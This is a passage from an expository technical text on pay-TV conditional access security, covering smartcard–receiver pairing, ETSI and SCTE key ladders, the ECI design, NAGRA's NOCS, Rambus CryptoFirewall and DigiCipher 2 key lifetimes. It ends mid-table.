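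Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Kuhn cited it when he advised designers to rely on flexible key management instead of obscure programming. Yet his account of Sky's series 10 card shows that a secret circuit can be useful, because it kept the algorithm off the internet and ended hobbyist emulators such as his. An attacker who has copied a program can start reading it immediately, while recovering a circuit takes laboratory work.

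Some ways of hiding a chip's design are too simple to make an attack much more expensive. Tarnovsky showed a Motorola card chip whose designers had scrambled the order of eight data wires, but a photograph of the chip revealed where the wires crossed. Anderson and Kuhn considered more elaborate tricks, such as fake transistors, and concluded that designers can delay a capable, motivated opponent and make the attack more expensive, but cannot keep a chip's contents secret.

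Delaying copiers is worth the expense in a replaceable card, because the circuit only has to remain secret until the next card arrives. But that delay is a poor reason to avoid review, since hidden mistakes can make a card very cheap to break. The maker of the Dallas DS5002FP, a security chip used in some pay-TV systems, advertised its security features as the most sophisticated in any microcontroller. Kuhn broke it in under three months with a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. The chip encrypted its program one byte at a time, so he had only 256 values to try at any memory address. By repeatedly feeding it encrypted instructions and watching the results, he learned enough to make it output its own memory.

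Public review might have found that flaw before the chip went on sale, but it would also have given pirates the design. A supplier can instead keep the design confidential and hire outside specialists to attack it, although fewer people will then look for mistakes and everyone else will have to trust the specialists' report. A design can begin in secret and still withstand exposure. The DVB scrambling algorithm leaked in 2002, and the attack that researchers published nine years later was barely practical. A card's custom circuit should meet the same standard, so that a pirate who pays to have it reverse engineered still has to extract keys from a card.

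## Tying the card to one receiver

Even a card that nobody can copy may expose the control word, because an ordinary DVB card sends it unencrypted through metal contacts that anyone can tap. Roelse notes that an attacker can generally read, alter or insert messages on this channel. A pirate can therefore read the control words and distribute them to customers, who insert them into receivers that have no valid card.

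Pairing addresses both problems by tying a card to one receiver. The card encrypts each control word under a pairing key that it shares with the receiver's chip, so no other receiver can use the card's output.

### How the card and receiver come to share a key

*Method and apparatus for controlling paired operation of a conditional access module* (Kahn and Levy, 2005), a DirecTV patent application filed in September 2002, describes the steps for tying a card to one receiver. The manufacturer first installs a secret receiver key in a security module inside the receiver. The key is unique to that receiver and linked to its serial number, and nothing outside the module can read it.

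When a subscriber activates a card, the operator chooses a pairing key and sends it in an EMM. The message contains two copies, one for the card to keep and one encrypted under the receiver key. The card stores its own copy and passes the other to the security module, which decrypts and stores it. From then on, the card encrypts every control word before releasing it. In the notation used earlier, the messages are:

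- EMM to the card: E<sub>card key</sub>(pairing key, E<sub>receiver key</sub>(pairing key))
- Card to receiver, once: E<sub>receiver key</sub>(pairing key)
- Card to receiver, every few seconds: E<sub>pairing key</sub>(control word)

The security module decrypts the control word and writes it straight into the descrambler's memory, so the decrypted word never crosses the receiver's main data connections, where other software could copy it.

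The card never holds the receiver key. A pirate who opens a card can therefore learn its pairing key but not the receiver key that protects the next pairing key, so the operator can recover by issuing a new card and a new pairing key.

Conax, another access-system supplier, sold a version called chipset pairing. *The Origin and Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in ST Chipsets* (2019), by the security research company Security Explorations, describes how it appears to work. The key ladder is very short: each chip contains a unique secret that decrypts a single pairing key, which decrypts the control words. At the Polish operator NC+, the cipher was triple DES, an older standard that applies the Data Encryption Standard three times.

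### Strong and weak pairing

Operators also use the word "pairing" for much weaker arrangements. The simplest is a serial-number check, in which the card works only if the receiver sends the right number. This stops a subscriber from lending the card to a neighbour with an ordinary receiver. But serial numbers are not secret, so a modified receiver can send the number the card requires. The card also releases control words unencrypted, so a pirate can intercept them without defeating the check.

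India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, requires operators to pair each box and card through the subscriber management system (*The Telecommunication (Broadcasting and Cable) Services Interconnection (Addressable Systems) (Third Amendment) Regulations*, 2021). The clause on pairing does not mention cryptography, so linking two serial numbers in a database might satisfy its wording. The rules also require the system to log every pairing and unpairing, which could help an auditor notice a card that keeps changing receivers.

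A stronger method is to encrypt the control word under a key held in the receiver's software. A pirate then can't get the control word just by tapping the card's contacts, but can still extract the key from the software or add a few instructions that record each control word after decryption. If every receiver of one model has the same key, extracting it once defeats the pairing on all of them. Kahn and Levy call this weak pairing, and point out that the descrambler operates just as it would with no pairing, because in both cases the receiver's software loads an unencrypted control word.

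In strong pairing, only the chip's hardware can use the key. Pirates who rewrite the receiver's software can still intercept the encrypted control words, but they have to attack the chip to decrypt them. If each chip has its own secret, keys taken from one receiver will not decrypt another's messages.

Even a well-protected key does little good if the chip also accepts unencrypted control words from elsewhere. In the system described by the patent application *Disabling a cleartext control word loading mechanism in a conditional access system* (European Patent Office, 2011), the operator sends a command along with an encrypted key for the chip, and the chip then blocks any unencrypted control word.

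### Selective pairing

Operators sometimes need to leave the unencrypted route open. A new receiver may have to show promotional channels before the customer has activated the card, and manufacturers may ship receivers that support strong pairing before suitable cards exist. Kahn and Levy proposed letting the operator decide channel by channel whether to require strong pairing. The chip would enforce that choice even if pirates had rewritten the receiver's software.

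Their method puts a one-bit flag inside the control word. Suppose the operator makes pairing compulsory on a film channel and scrambles it with control words whose flag is 1. If a pirate steals one and loads it unencrypted into a receiver, the chip changes the flag to 0 before passing the control word to the descrambler. The changed control word is a different key, so the film stays scrambled. Setting the flag to 0 beforehand produces the same wrong key. On a promotional channel, the operator uses control words whose flag is already 0, so the chip leaves them unchanged.

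The scheme can also retire old pairing keys. Each pairing key includes a number called the pairing epoch, which changes when the operator renews keys across the network. The key also includes a mask that marks which bits of the control word the chip should overwrite with the epoch.

For example, suppose the mask covers the last four bits of the first byte, and the network has just moved from epoch 4 (0100 in binary) to epoch 5 (0101). The operator scrambles the film with control words whose first byte ends in 0101. An up-to-date receiver overwrites those bits with 0101, which leaves the control word unchanged. A receiver with an old pairing key overwrites them with 0100 and gets the wrong control word. Without this step, a pirate who had extracted an old pairing key could keep using it to encrypt stolen control words for that receiver.

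The operator can set the flag to 0 everywhere while it sends out new keys, then enforce the keys one channel at a time. Customers who missed the update would lose a few channels at first, which would spread out their complaints.

Fixing four epoch bits and the flag makes the control word easier to guess, because it cuts the number of possible values to 1/32. Four bits also allow only 16 epochs. Kahn and Levy thought a successful guessing attack extremely unlikely because control words change so often, but they did not want to give up the bits permanently. An operator could issue a new mask that covers fewer bits, or set the flag to 1 in only some of the control words. If half of them had the flag set to 1, an unauthorised receiver would lose about half the film, which should put off most viewers.

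Kahn and Levy's application describes a design but reports no trial of it, so it is not evidence that DirecTV's cards worked this way.

### Recovering when the operator's own keys leak

In the arrangement Kahn and Levy describe, to encrypt a new pairing key for a chip, the operator needs that chip's receiver key or help from someone who has it. If a list of receiver keys leaked, pirates could decrypt the pairing keys of every receiver on it. The operator could not fix this by sending new keys, because it cannot change the secrets fixed in the chips.

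According to Roelse, existing protocols that protected control words both from theft and from use in unauthorised receivers all relied on a secret that could leak. Some used a copy of the chip's secret, and others used a private signing key that the chip was built to trust. If either leaked, the operator had to replace every decoder that depended on it.

Roelse's own protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. It works as follows:

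1. Each chip has its own private key. A trusted third party keeps a record of the public key but never holds the private one.
2. The operator creates a long-term key for the chip, which acts as the pairing key. It encrypts this under the chip's public key and signs the result together with the chip's identity. An EMM delivers the signed message to the card, along with a copy of the long-term key for the card's own use. The chip checks the signature and the identity, then decrypts the long-term key.
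3. For each new control word, the operator chooses a random number r and calculates K = h(r ‖ PK<sub>A</sub>). K is the control word, PK<sub>A</sub> is the operator's public signing key, ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end, and h is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse.
4. The ECM carries r instead of the control word. The card encrypts r under the long-term key, and the chip decrypts it and repeats the calculation.

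Only the messages in the second step differ from chip to chip, and the operator does not have to send new ones every few seconds. All subscribers can still receive the same ECMs, so the protocol suits one-way broadcasting.

The hash makes it safe for the chip to accept messages from any operator without checking who that operator is. A pirate could create a signing key and use it to send the chip a valid long-term key, but the chip would include the pirate's public key in the hash input. To make the chip produce a stolen control word, the pirate would need to find a different input with the same hash, which should be infeasible. The pirate cannot use the real operator's public key, because that would require forging the operator's signature. Different operators can therefore use the same chip without trusting one another.

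If pirates steal every secret held by the operator, the third party and the cards, they still do not have the chips' private keys, because nobody kept copies. Once the operator and third party secure their systems, they can create new signing keys, the third party can certify the chips' public keys again, and the operator can send out new long-term keys. The receivers do not need replacing, though the cards or their software may.

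This works only if the chips remain secure. Roelse supports the protocol with a theoretical argument rather than evidence from use. According to a later version of the paper, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, included the protocol in a 2017 standard.

### What pairing prevents

The table assumes strong pairing and a chip that refuses unencrypted control words for the channels concerned.

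| What the pirate does | Effect of pairing |
|---|---|
| Moves a valid card to another receiver | Stops it, because the other chip cannot decrypt the card's output |
| Taps a card and sends its output to other people | Stops it, unless the pirate also has the pairing key |
| Loads stolen control words into a genuine receiver | Stops it, unless the pirate has that receiver's current pairing key |
| Copies all of a card's secrets into another card | The copy works only in the original card's receiver |
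| Alters a card to unlock unpaid channels | None, if the card stays in its own receiver |
| Builds a receiver that does the card's work in software | None |
| Restreams the decrypted programme | None |

Pairing makes an exact copy of a card much harder to sell, though it does not make the card harder to open. A customer with a genuine receiver would need a clone that contained that receiver's pairing key. A pirate could avoid this by selling a complete receiver instead. ViewTech's boxes were complete receivers, so pairing on Dish's own equipment would not have stopped them.

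A stolen pairing key is much more useful to a pirate than a stolen control word, which expires within seconds. The pirate keeps paying for one subscription, intercepts the encrypted control words from the card, decrypts each one with the pairing key and sends it to customers. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) warns that a single pairing key can supply many pirate viewers. Rambus was selling a chip component meant to make pairing keys unnecessary, but the danger was real, since Security Explorations had extracted a Conax pairing key from a receiver chip.

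The pirate may need more than one subscription. According to Kahn and Levy, most receivers then could decrypt only one programme at a time, so a pirate service offering 20 channels would have needed about 20 cards and the pairing key for each card's receiver. That is a small expense for a service with thousands of customers.

Changing the pairing key shuts out a pirate who has stolen only that key, but one who also has the receiver key can decrypt the replacement. The operator must then find the subscription, perhaps by using traitor tracing (methods for working out which authorised device is leaking keys), and cancel it. The operator must also ban the receiver, or the pirate could open another account and pair a new card with the same broken chip. TRAI requires systems to be able to blacklist both card and receiver numbers, so that neither device can go back into use.

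### Faulty receivers and old ones

Pairing makes a removable card less convenient. If a receiver breaks, the subscriber cannot use the card in a spare one until the operator has paired the two. Some operators let customers start the pairing themselves. *Anleitung* (2015), the German operator htp's instructions for subscribers, sends them to a website to pair their card with a cable receiver or plug-in television module. It says the channels' licensors demand pairing as protection against copying. The German service HD+ reserves the right in its customer terms to restrict a card to one assigned receiver and to enforce this by pairing.

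An operator can let customers change receivers without letting them share a subscription. If the card uses only its newest pairing key, the old receiver stops working when the new one starts. But the system has to keep accurate records, and a mistake can leave a paying customer without television.

Old receivers are more expensive to deal with, because an operator cannot add a secure hardware key to a chip that lacks one. My TV, a Nigerian satellite operator, introduced Conax pairing when it was about to replace its subscribers' receivers anyway, before a planned move to more efficient video compression. *Sub-Sahara Africa's 'My TV' Secures DTH Operations With Conax Chipset Pairing* (Digital TV News, 2012) announced that both the standard- and high-definition replacements would support pairing. My TV also hoped to shut out receiver models it had not approved. The announcement came before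 My TV replaced the receivers, so it gives no evidence of how well pairing worked.

Old receivers can undermine the security of new ones until all the old ones are gone. Because subscribers' receivers use the same control words, a pirate needs only one receiver that leaks them. If an operator with ten million receivers has replaced 99% of them, each of the remaining 100,000 can still supply control words for any channel it is allowed to show. According to Rambus, the risk depends on the weakest box, because pirates can choose which model to attack.

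Selective pairing does not remove this problem. In Kahn and Levy's design, a card in an older receiver computes the finished control word, because the receiver cannot apply the epoch itself. A pirate can record that control word even on a channel where pairing is compulsory for newer receivers. Newer receivers will not accept it unencrypted, but any old or unofficial receiver without the check will.

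Operators can limit the damage by reserving valuable channels for receivers with strong pairing. Rambus advised them to introduce better security along with features such as high-definition or 4K pictures. Old receivers could keep the standard-definition version of a channel, scrambled with different control words, so a pirate who tapped an old receiver would get only the poorer picture. Rambus also recommended starting early so that fewer old boxes would need replacing later. This reasoning is sound, although Rambus sold security for new boxes and stood to benefit from the advice.

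Conax tried to prevent manufacturers from introducing new weak models. It had previously given them information and guidelines, but receivers with chipset pairing had to pass a functionality test and a security evaluation. By September 2008, more than 40 companies were marketing devices that supported chipset pairing, according to Digital TV News' *Conax with extra level of content security through Chipset Pairing* (2008). Conax's chief executive said that receiver security had improved significantly, although she gave no figures. Testing ensures that each model meets a minimum standard on the day of the test, but if someone later finds a flaw in an approved chip, the operator has to replace every receiver that contains it or accept that pirates can use those receivers to obtain everyone's control words.

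## Building a key ladder into the receiver chip

Strong pairing works only if the receiver's chip can use a secret that the rest of the receiver cannot read. The hardware that makes this possible is called a key ladder. It starts with a secret fixed in the chip and uses each key to decrypt the next one, ending with the control word. Conax's ladder had only one key between the chip's secret and the control word. The standard ladder in ETSI's *K-LAD Functional Specification* (2010) has several keys between them, and different operators can use it on the same chip without learning each other's keys.

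ETSI based its standard on a design that was already in use. The idea goes back at least to 2003, when Sony applied for the patent *Mechanism for Protecting the Transfer of Digital Content* (Candelore, 2013). The patent proposed doing all the decryption and descrambling inside a single chip to stop control word sharing.

### Making the root key

Each chip has a public 64-bit identity number, which software can read, and its own 128-bit secret, called the secret chipset key (SCK). The chip's permanent memory holds a disguised version of the SCK, and a secret circuit converts it back. A pirate who read the memory would still have to reverse engineer the circuit. ETSI recommends a different circuit for every chip model where feasible.

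ETSI allowed early chips to use the SCK itself as the root key, but then every operator whose customers had that chip would need to know the same secret. Later chips produce a different root key for each vendor by combining the SCK with a vendor ID, a public number that identifies an operator, a receiver manufacturer or an access-system supplier.

ETSI did not specify the exact calculations. The Society of Cable Telecommunications Engineers (SCTE), an American standards body, later did so in *Open Media Security (OMS) Root Key Derivation Profiles and Test Vectors* (2018), which offers several versions. The simplest one based on AES, a widely used standard cipher, has three steps. In these steps, V is the vendor ID with enough zeros in front to fill 16 bytes, and M is a secret mask key built into the chip.

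1. SCK<sub>V</sub> = E<sub>SCK</sub>(V)
2. Seed<sub>V</sub> = E<sub>M</sub>(V)
3. K3 = E<sub>SCK<sub>V</sub></sub>(Seed<sub>V</sub>) ⊕ Seed<sub>V</sub>

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two values bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. K3 is the root key.

The calculation has two branches so that no outside organisation needs to know everything. A licensing authority keeps the SCKs and gives the operator a list of chip identities, each with its SCK<sub>V</sub>. The chip maker gives the operator one Seed<sub>V</sub> for the whole chip model. Only the operator has both, so only it can calculate K3 for each chip.

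The ⊕ in the third step protects this separation. Without it, a licensing authority that learned one chip's K3 could decrypt it to get Seed<sub>V</sub>, then work out that operator's K3 for every other chip of the same model. The separation still requires some trust in the chip maker, which builds the circuits and programs the disguised secrets into them. If it kept copies, it could presumably calculate the root keys.

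### Following one control word down the ladder

The operator and the chip now share K3, although the operator has never sent it. The operator chooses two more keys, K2 and K1, and the receiver passes three encrypted values to the ladder:

- E<sub>K3</sub>(K2)
- E<sub>K2</sub>(K1)
- E<sub>K1</sub>(control word)

The chip uses K3 to decrypt K2, K2 to decrypt K1, and K1 to decrypt the control word, which goes straight to the descrambler. In a system with cards, K1 can serve as the pairing key. The operator can replace K1 or K2 by sending new messages, while the SCK stays in place for the life of the chip.

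SCTE publishes sample values that chip makers can use to check their work, and the table uses them to trace one control word through the whole ladder. The sample SCK is the phrase "welcometomyparty" in the standard computer code for text, and the vendor ID is 2A42 in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters. The table shows only the first four of each value's 16 bytes. D<sub>K</sub>(x) means x decrypted with the key K.

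| Calculation in the chip | Result begins |
|---|---|
| SCK<sub>V</sub> = E<sub>SCK</sub>(V) | D4 54 0B A3 |
| Seed<sub>V</sub> = E<sub>M</sub>(V) | 4D B0 F4 D5 |
| K3 = E<sub>SCK<sub>V</sub></sub>(Seed<sub>V</sub>) ⊕ Seed<sub>V</sub> | E3 91 61 63 |
| K2 = D<sub>K3</sub>(20 21 22 23 …) | FA A3 62 9B |
| K1 = D<sub>K2</sub>(10 11 12 13 …) | E7 D3 6B 20 |
| Control word = D<sub>K1</sub>(5F 5F 40 3A …) | 68 E1 DA 5B |

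The descrambler then applies the control word to the broadcast. In SCTE's sample packet, the scrambled contents begin 34 8B 0C FE and the descrambled contents begin 23 BE 84 E1.

Someone tapping the connections between the receiver's software and the ladder would see only the three bracketed values in the lower half of the table, which are useless without K3. ETSI allows less than a millisecond from loading the ladder to the start of descrambling, so the extra steps do not noticeably slow channel changes.

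### What the receiver's software may touch

A receiver's main processor runs the menus, the programme guide and much other software, which a pirate who owns the receiver may be able to change. ETSI therefore assumes that the processor is not secure. Its software may pass encrypted keys into the ladder, but it must not read the SCK, K3, K2, K1 or any other key that the ladder decrypts, even if the processor is on the same piece of silicon as the ladder.

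Without the ban on reading, a pirate could read K1, decrypt every control word sent under it, and pass them on. ETSI also forbids the processor to write these keys directly. Otherwise, a pirate could put a K1 of his own choosing into the ladder, encrypt a stolen control word under it, and have the chip use that control word as if it came from the operator.

Software may never read the control word, but some receivers let software write an unencrypted one into the descrambler, which bypasses the ladder. ETSI requires chips to offer a way to disable this route permanently by setting a bit in one-time-programmable memory, either at the chip factory or when the receiver is built. Permanence matters because a pirate's software could undo any setting that software can reverse. However, the manufacturer has to decide whether to disable the route before knowing every network the receiver will be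 used on.

The rules also have to cover what software can do by using permitted operations in the wrong order. ETSI lets chip makers build ladders with more than three steps, but it forbids one that can run at different lengths from the same starting key. Suppose a chip could run either three or four steps, and an operator sent keys meant for four:

1. The pirate tells the chip to stop after three steps. K1 comes out at the point where the chip expects a control word, so the chip loads K1 into the descrambler.
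2. The pirate feeds the encrypted control word into the descrambler as though it were part of a television programme.
3. If the ladder and the descrambler use compatible ciphers, the descrambler decrypts the control word with K1 and delivers it as clear content, which software can read.

The pirate never reads a protected register. A designer who needs both a long and a short ladder can avoid the problem by deriving a separate root key for each. Keys meant for the long ladder then give meaningless results in the short one.

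### Checking that the chip is genuine

The same keys let an operator's equipment test whether it is dealing with a genuine chip. The tester sends the chip a vendor ID, an encrypted K2 and a nonce, which is a number used only once. The chip decrypts K2 in the usual way and then makes two more calculations:

- A = D<sub>K2</sub>(K2)
- Reply = D<sub>A</sub>(nonce)

In the first line, the chip decrypts K2 using K2 itself as the key. A tester that knows K2 can work out A and compare the chip's reply with the correct one. The nonce is new each time, so an impostor can't reuse a recorded reply. In SCTE's example, the nonce begins A0 A1 A2 A3 and the reply begins 4F 92 6A 71.

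The chip uses the extra key A for replies and K2 for the ladder so that a pirate cannot use the replies to obtain K1. Decrypting the nonce with K2 directly would also prove that the chip knows K2, but the chip gives its reply to the main processor. A pirate could then send E<sub>K2</sub>(K1) in place of the nonce, and the chip would decrypt it and return K1.

A satellite operator without a return channel cannot receive the reply, but a card in the receiver could check it. ETSI also allows the receiver to use a key derived from A to confirm that messages came from a source that has K2.

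### Several operators on one chip

Suppose two operators, Alpha and Beta, use receivers with the same chip, and somebody steals Alpha's file of root keys. The thief can decrypt the keys Alpha sends to those chips, and therefore Alpha's control words. Beta's keys remain secret, because Beta has a different vendor ID and the thief cannot work backwards from Alpha's K3 to the SCK. So Beta does not have to trust Alpha's security staff, and each company can recover from a leak independently.

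An attack on the chip itself defeats this separation. A pirate who extracts a chip's SCK and mask key can calculate that chip's root key for every vendor ID, but can't do the same for other chips. A leak of the licensing authority's list of SCKs would be much worse. According to SCTE, several models can share a mask key, so a pirate with that list might need to open only one chip to calculate the root keys for all the others that share its mask key.

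The ladder also does not check whose programme a control word belongs to. A pirate with Alpha's K3 for a customer's receiver could invent a K2 and a K1, encrypt a control word stolen from Beta, and load all three under Alpha's vendor ID. The descrambler would then unlock Beta's channel. The pirate would still have to steal Beta's control words, but Alpha's leak would have provided many receivers that accept them. This attack follows from the published design, but neither ETSI nor SCTE reported it.

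### ETSI's second ladder

ETSI's *Embedded Common Interface (ECI) for exchangeable CA/DRM solutions* (2017) closes this gap. ECI is a design for receivers that can switch access systems by downloading software. Its ladder is based on Roelse's protocol, so the hash that produces each control word includes the operator's public key. As a result, Alpha's key cannot be used to load Beta's control words.

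ETSI had to extend the protocol for broadcasts that serve several access systems at once. If each system put only its own public key into the hash, each would get a different control word for the same programme. The ladder therefore accepts up to 16 public keys and includes all of them. Before using a long-term key, the chip checks that one of the permitted systems signed it and that the message names this chip. It then calculates

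control word = the first N bits of SHA-256(r ‖ usage rules ‖ other data ‖ PK<sub>1</sub> ‖ … ‖ PK<sub>m</sub>)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, r is the random number that the operator sent in encrypted form, PK<sub>1</sub> to PK<sub>m</sub> are the public keys, and N is the length of the control word.

The usage rules state which scrambling methods the descrambler may use with this control word, and whether it may encrypt as well as decrypt. Software supplies the rules, so a pirate could try to change them, but any change produces the wrong control word. The hash also appears to make it safe for this ladder to vary in length, from one long-term key to 24. If a pirate stops the ladder early, an intermediate key goes through the hash before reaching the descrambler, and the result cannot decrypt anything meant for that key.

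As in Roelse's protocol, nobody outside the chip has to hold a copy of its private key, whereas the older ladder's licensing authority holds every SCK. But ETSI only recommends that the chip generate its own key pair. A manufacturer may instead generate the private keys elsewhere and load them into the chips, as long as it protects them on the way. If the manufacturer keeps a list of these keys, a thief could steal the list, and the main advantage over the older ladder would be lost.

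The older ladder uses only ciphers in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. ECI's also needs 2,048-bit RSA, a form of public-key encryption that requires far more calculation. *Summary of discussion points on Embedded Common Interface (ECI)* (2020), from the United Nations' telecommunications standards body, ITU-T, records Australia's argument that ECI's cryptography was too complex to build directly into hardware and would require an extra security processor. Samsung, which makes both receivers and chips, expected higher silicon costs with no benefit to manufacturers. Critics also pointed out that the full specification was more than 500 pages long and that nobody had implemented it. ECI's editors replied that modern chips could handle the work. Neither side offered measurements in that summary.

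ITU-T nevertheless issued its own version of the ladder in *Embedded common interface for exchangeable CA/DRM solutions*. The older approach also continued in a separate ITU-T standard, *Downloadable conditional access system for unidirectional networks* (2022), which includes root key derivation, a three-level ladder and a challenge-response test. SCTE also reaffirmed its version of the 2010 design in 2024.

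### NAGRA's on-chip block

NAGRA, the supplier behind Nagravision, instead designed its own circuit, NAGRA On-Chip Security (NOCS), which it first offered in 2002. NAGRA's *Security Services Platform Features* explains that chip makers receive NOCS as a netlist, a file listing the circuit's components and how they connect. They build it into their own chips, and NAGRA then tests whether the result works and is secure.

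NAGRA runs a second certification programme for complete receivers, because a manufacturer can install a secure chip and then fail to use its protections. The programme covers the access system, the software that starts the receiver, and the mechanism for downloading updates.

Advanced Television's *Entropic to embed Nagra NOCS 3 security* (2014) describes NOCS as moving key security functions from the rest of the receiver into the main chip. NAGRA does not publish the proprietary ladders and algorithms it says NOCS uses, so outsiders cannot compare the equations with ETSI's or check whether NOCS has the same gap between operators. NAGRA also says NOCS can be customised in the field to separate one customer or market from another, which suggests something similar to vendor-specific roots.

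Many chips contain NOCS, but the company's figures differ. An announcement in Digital TV News, *Nagra-certified Secure Video/Audio Chipsets Surpass 80 Million Mark* (2011), said that chip makers had produced more than 80 million since 2003, nearly 22 million of them in 2010. Kudelski IoT, part of the same group, claims more than 100 million chips and over 500 designs, while NAGRA's own documentation lists only 30 million chips and about 30 designs. These lower figures are probably left over from an older edition of the page, because it names version 3.1 as the latest, and chip makers began adopting version 3 only after the 80 million announcement (Digital TV News, *Broadcom embeds latest generation of NAGRA-On-Chip Security*, 2011). None of these figures measures how well NOCS resisted attack.

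### CryptoFirewall

Rambus aimed to make the pairing key unnecessary by putting a separate security core, called CryptoFirewall, inside the receiver's chip to do part of the card's work. The core has its own permanent memory for keys and a private connection for delivering them. When an ECM arrives, the card and the core each contribute to the control word, and a hardware circuit combines their contributions just before descrambling.

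The card then outputs only part of what is needed to compute the control word, so a pirate who taps its contacts does not get a usable one. The card no longer sends anything that needs a pairing key, so there is no such key to extract. The receiver's software cannot intercept the control word either, because it is not complete until the combining circuit.

The design resembles one in an earlier American patent that Candelore summarises. In that patent, a small cryptographic unit protects a memory that the main control processor cannot reach, so the keys can stay safe even if a pirate takes over the processor.

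Rambus goes further and claims that CryptoFirewall maintains security even if the rest of the chip is compromised. This is hard to accept in full, because every subscriber to a broadcast channel still needs the same control word, which must pass from the combining circuit to a descrambler elsewhere in the chip. A fault that let a pirate read the descrambler's key would expose the control word even if the core worked as intended. A pirate who extracted the core's own keys could also try to do the core's part of the calculation in software. CryptoFirewall removes one valuable secret but makes others more important, so its strength depends on how well Rambus protected the core. Rambus published no independent test results with the claim.

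The table compares the four designs.

| | ETSI's 2010 ladder | ETSI's ECI ladder | NOCS | CryptoFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secret in the chip | A secret key, the SCK | A private key | Not published | Keys in the core's own memory |
| Who else holds it | The licensing authority | Nobody, if the chip generates it | Not published | Not published |
| Protection against loading another operator's control words | Fails if the pirate has any operator's root key for that chip | The hash gives the wrong control word | Not published | Not published |
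| Who designs the circuit | Each chip maker | Each chip maker | NAGRA | Rambus |
| Use | In deployed receivers before 2010 | None by 2020, according to critics | Over 80 million chips by 2011, according to NAGRA | On sale by 2015 |

### Standard or proprietary

NAGRA's *Cardless Without Compromise Part 1* (2016) makes the most forceful case against standard ladders. NAGRA argues that a ladder used by many operators offers pirates the biggest possible reward, because one successful attack would affect all of them. It adds that anyone can read ETSI's specification, and that access-system suppliers who rely on it must trust chip makers to build it correctly. NAGRA was selling the alternative, and it aimed the white paper at competitors whose products used the ETSI ladder.

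The argument about a shared target is weaker than it sounds. Each chip has its own SCK, so extracting one does not unlock the others, and the specification does not reveal any keys. NAGRA is right that a flaw in the design itself would affect every operator using it. But NOCS is a shared target too, because NAGRA supplies the same circuit to many chip makers, and a mistake in its netlist could appear in all their chips. With ETSI's ladder, each manufacturer builds its own circuit from the specification, so a mistake by one need not affect the rest.

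NAGRA's argument about chip makers' mistakes is stronger. It says that such mistakes had already exposed some access systems to control word sharing, and the flaws that Security Explorations found in STMicroelectronics chips are a documented case. A specialist that designs the circuit and then inspects the finished chip may well prevent some of these mistakes. But an independent laboratory could inspect a standard ladder in the same way, so inspection does not require a secret design.

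Secrecy slows attackers, as the custom circuits in Sky's cards showed. But the delay helps less in a receiver chip than in a replaceable card, because a receiver may stay in a customer's home for ten years or more. NAGRA warns that if pirates break the chip, the usual remedy is to replace the whole receiver.

NAGRA also quotes a review by the consultancy Farncombe, which concluded that an attack on NOCS would be "hard to execute in a useful way". Farncombe compared NOCS with systems that relied on software and the standard ladder alone. Its conclusion therefore covers NAGRA's whole package, including its means of enforcing viewers' rights, and does not show that a secret ladder is safer than a public one. NAGRA published only a short extract, so readers cannot see what Farncombe tested.

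Supporters of a standard want receivers that work on any network. ETSI's 2010 ladder lets an operator adopt a new access system without changing the receivers already in people's homes. This helps security as well as competition, because an operator whose supplier has failed can move to another one. An operator that depends on a proprietary block has less freedom, although NAGRA says chips containing NOCS can run several suppliers' systems. According to NAGRA's documentation, one of its own products can also use another company's hardware secret, or even one held in software.

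Governments and companies disagreed on the same question when ITU-T considered ECI in 2020. Israel asked for a separate ladder for each access-system supplier, so that a breach of one would not spread to others. ECI's editors refused because the common ladder let customers switch systems. Israel's proposal would help if pirates broke one supplier's ladder and used it to read that supplier's control words. But all the ladders on a chip would feed the same descrambler, so pirates could also use the broken ladder to load control words stolen from other suppliers, and each additional ladder would give them another circuit to try.

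Public review is the other main argument for a standard, but a specification can be published without anyone examining it carefully. Sky asked for an independent professional body to review ECI before it went further. The editors answered that two and a half years of work by ITU experts was the best possible peer review, though those experts were also helping to write the specification. Sky had its own interest in the outcome because it expected new chips for ECI to be expensive. Roelse, whose protocol ECI uses, worked for Irdeto, another access-system supplier.

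The 2010 ladder was also less public than NAGRA suggested. ETSI published the order of the steps but allowed secret functions for disguising the SCK and deriving the root key. SCTE discourages that version, mainly because undisclosed algorithms might contain patented technology. SCTE's own versions make the root-key calculations public and keep the SCK and the mask key secret. This is closer to Kerckhoffs' principle. A reviewer can check the mathematics without learning anything that would open a receiver.

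Neither side published figures comparing how often pirates had broken standard and proprietary ladders. Such a comparison would have to separate the ladder's design from the quality of the chip around it. ETSI leaves a licensing authority to set the rules for making the hardware resistant to attack, and SCTE's sample values test only whether the chip computes the correct outputs, so a chip can pass and still leak its keys. Rambus reported that the security of receiver chips varied greatly, and that an attacker could sometimes recover a key by holding a coil of wire over a working chip and analysing the signals it picked up.

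## Choosing how often each key changes

A stolen key may give a pirate a fraction of a second of one channel or several years of every channel, depending on which key it is and how soon the operator replaces it. Operators change some keys several times a second and keep others for years, so they choose the interval at each level separately. DigiCipher 2 is a useful example because Gerlinsky's 2016 talk and slides give the interval for every key.

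### DigiCipher 2's four levels

The manufacturer gives each box three seed keys at the factory, and these never change. The operator uses them to encrypt a category key, which it sends to each box in an individually addressed EMM. All boxes authorised for at least one of the operator's channels have the same category key.

Below the category key, each channel has its own program key, which lasts for a day or for one pay-per-view event. The operator broadcasts it in an ECM, encrypted under the category key. A separate ECM carries a counter, which goes up by one each time the bottom key changes. The box encrypts this counter under the program key to get the working key, which does the job of a DVB control word. In the notation used earlier:

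- EMM: E<sub>seed keys</sub>(category key)
- Program-key ECM: E<sub>category key</sub>(program key)
- Counter ECM: the counter, unencrypted
- Working key = E<sub>program key</sub>(counter)

The working key lasts 133 milliseconds, or in some cases one second. One of the messages Gerlinsky captured makes a program key valid for 648,000 counts, or 7.5 working keys a second over 24 hours. By comparison, Gerlinsky says DVB systems usually change their control word every five to 30 seconds, which is between 17,280 and 2,880 control words a day.

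The category key typically changes every month, but he found that many cable operators changed it much less often and that some had used the same one for years.

The chip also contains a few keys that never change, for free previews. Any box that has ever had a subscription can use them. A leak of these keys would do the operator little harm, because the previews are already free.

### What a leaked key opens

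Suppose an operator has 200 channels and a million subscribers, of whom 300,000 take its film channel. The table shows what a pirate gains from each key.

| Leaked key | Boxes entitled to it | What it opens | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
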